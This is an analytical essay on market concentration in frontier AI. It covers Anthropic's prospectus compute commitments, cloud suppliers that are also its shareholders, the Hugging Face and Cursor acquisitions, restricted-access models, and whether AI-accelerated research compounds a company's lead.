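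A week later the published total more than doubled. The amended prospectus put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). Most of the increase probably came from counting more kinds of contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) had already reached as much as $750 billion from the October filing by including chip leases.

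Anthropic may never pay all of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend on data centers. About $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That leaves roughly $682 billion without such conditions. Half of the full amount is due by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments because those arrangements have no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

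Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is one of its less binding ones. Anthropic agreed to spend "up to $120.5 billion" over terms extending into 2029, according to the prospectus as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. But from March the agreement allows termination on 90 days' notice, Infobae reports. If it ended at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay about $19 billion for the six months from December to May, plus whatever it had paid before the full capacity was available. Kahn's figure of "at least $389.9 billion" for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX includes the full $120.5 billion, so it is not a true minimum.

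Research costs favour large developers because they do not rise with the number of customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that $2.4 billion was computing, about $6.5 billion went mainly on research, or 40% of revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend four times its own revenue to match it. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this exceeds the whole computing bill and probably includes other research costs.)

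Large developers can also get computing power more cheaply by signing multi-year contracts. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more than it had under contract and bought $5 billion's worth at short notice. According to its prospectus, such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The purchase helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A small developer that cannot promise years of payments may always have to pay the higher price.

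Suppliers will even guarantee a large customer's debts, a risk few startups could persuade them to take. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion.

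But scale also exposes Anthropic to financial risk. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service, and many can leave with little or no notice. Amodei said early in 2026 that "you go bankrupt" if growth was five times a year instead of ten.

These fixed costs give Anthropic a stronger motive to use the tactics its critics dislike. When a customer leaves for a cheaper model, a company that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them loses the revenue and saves almost nothing. Because heavy spending makes keeping customers more important, scale and tactics are hard to separate as causes of concentration.

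Scale only partly determines who can build a strong model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within about three months of the frontier when it was published, despite American chip controls, and Amazon did worse with far easier access to chips. Moonshot may have owed part of its progress to distillation, in which case a successful campaign against distillation would widen the gap that scale creates. Otherwise, the campaign would matter less, and so would owning the most chips.

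### Suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

Anthropic's prospectus describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The sums below come from the prospectus, as Hindustan Times, Infobae, Observer and UA.News reported them.

| Company | Money invested in Anthropic | Computing for Anthropic | Sells Claude | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
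| Amazon | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Yes | Yes, including Ergo |
| Google | About $23 billion, with $20 billion more tied to targets | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Yes | Gemini and Gemma |
| Microsoft | Part of a $26 billion private share sale | At least $44.9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Part of the same sale | Processors, through SpaceX and others | No | Open-weight models |
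| Broadcom | Part of the same sale, and up to $42 billion in convertible notes | About $161 billion in equipment leases | No | No |

These ties can soften competition even without an agreement to compete less. To use invented figures, suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude but buys Claude through Google's cloud. If Google keeps a $20 fee and Anthropic spends $40 of the remainder on Google's chips, Google still takes in $60, and its Anthropic shares may also gain value. Google therefore has less to lose from Claude's success than OpenAI does.

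Anthropic's strategic partners get little formal control from their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The founders hold a majority of votes on most matters, and a trust of people with no financial stake can choose most of the board. A cloud company's power over Anthropic comes more from supplying it with chips and handling nearly half of Anthropic's sales.

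Anthropic is trying to reduce that dependence. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land, electricity and staff for data centres, and Anthropic will lease the capacity. According to UA.News, it has also written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can move some work if one supplier raises prices. A smaller developer would struggle to pay for either the leases or the software.

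Regulators have examined the shareholdings but left them in place. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a full merger investigation. It did not believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but in March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked for advance notice of new investments instead. Those decisions predate most of the sums in the table.

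### Buying the places where developers meet

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face is the main host of open-weight models, including those of Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia sells more chips when people download more models, so it has little reason to close the site. It might still steer developers towards models and software that run best on its own chips, or study the download figures to learn which rival products are gaining users.

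Two earlier merger cases suggest how a regulator might view a purchase of Hugging Face. In 2018, the European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. It reasoned that Microsoft would drive programmers to other sites if it made GitHub less open. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals used, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later. Hugging Face looks more like GitHub, because developers can upload the same weights elsewhere, whereas chipmakers could not easily replace Arm's designs. But a new site would need to attract Hugging Face's users as well as copy its files.

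SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, only about two months after announcing it. Companies making acquisitions of this size in the United States normally have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. No American regulator had stopped the deal by the time it closed, though the authorities can also challenge a merger afterwards. The purchase turned Cursor from an independent buyer of several companies' models into part of a company that makes its own, and OpenAI soon threatened to stop supplying it.

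The two acquisitions give Nvidia and SpaceX influence over how developers find and choose models, but neither immediately gives its buyer a better model. SpaceX might also learn from how programmers use Cursor. Such acquisitions concentrate access to customers more than capability, and scale alone would not have produced them.

### Models that go to selected users first

Anthropic sells its strongest models in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are variants of the same underlying model, but only organisations that pass checks for cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos, according to Observer. Google also restricted access at first to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

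Developers have a good safety reason to limit access to a model in cybersecurity, where defenders benefit from a head start. But limiting access also lets a developer choose which businesses get that advantage. A bank with Mythos can use it to look for flaws in its software, while a competing bank may have to use a weaker tool. The risk of favouritism would be smaller if developers published their criteria for access and applied them both to their own partners and to customers of rival clouds.

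A developer might keep its best model for its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the right strategy depends on the developer's lead. A company that is far ahead can sell access at a high price. If several companies are level, the profit is in the products they build on their models. A company with a narrow lead may do best to withhold its model and use it to build software that competitors cannot match with older models.

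Sam Altman has rejected the idea for OpenAI, saying in an interview that concentration of power with AI is "a terrifying thing". Anthropic is also unlikely to do it for now, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying for what they used, and it could not easily give up that income with $70.7 billion falling due within a year. Withholding a new model temporarily costs much less, and it lets the developer use the model for its own research before anyone outside can.

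### Whether AI research compounds the lead

Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI, described in its prospectus, could also concentrate capability. If a leading model speeds up work on its successor, a small lead could become impossible for others to close. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress in one year matches what the company would otherwise expect in two and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

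*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not concluded that any existing model met the threshold. The technical report on Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not.

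METR's review of Anthropic's internal data supports part of this. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers believed AI's own help explained much of the speed-up. They calculated that the private figures behind Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires.

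In that August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two and was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By his account, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

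Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's published findings. McCandlish said publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but the secrecy keeps knowledge as well as models inside the leading companies.

Faster progress concentrates capability only if followers speed up less. If two developers are level and one starts improving twice as fast, after a year it is ahead by a year of ordinary progress, but if both double their pace, neither pulls ahead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which growth curves best predicted later results and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several developers make such models,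 and DeepSeek published the weights of one in January 2025.

Anthropic did not pull away from its competitors in the months when its research was supposedly accelerating. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when many users disliked its recent Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, after more than doubling the quarter before. Research gains could compound more strongly with later models, as Anthropic expects, but so far compounding has not kept any company ahead for long.

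### Seventeen changes of leader

From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This is strong evidence against one company having a permanent lead, but weaker evidence that newcomers can reach the top. If three companies each released a model every 21 weeks, evenly spaced, and each new model took the lead, the lead would change every seven weeks even if no fourth company ever reached the top. When the leaders are nearly level, small differences in test results can also change the order.

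Whether new firms can enter is a better test of whether the group is closed, and the evidence is mixed. According to Big Technology, there may be five, six or seven developers at the top, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese open-weight developers. SpaceX's AI business, which began as xAI in 2023, shows that a newcomer with enough money can get close. But most of these companies had a large business or a very rich owner behind them, and Moonshot, which relied on venture capital, was still months behind on Epoch's and Raschka's measures.

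Rivalry within a small group can still benefit customers a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices sharply in the summer of 2026, and a customer who dislikes one can usually move to the other. But one company overtaking another does not help customers with restrictions that the leaders share. Both companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a startup that wants to do this needs an open-weight model with a more permissive licence or a new closed developer that offers different terms.

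The companies that own the computing power are also much harder to displace than the leading model. A model typically leads for about seven weeks, while Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run until 2033 and 2036.
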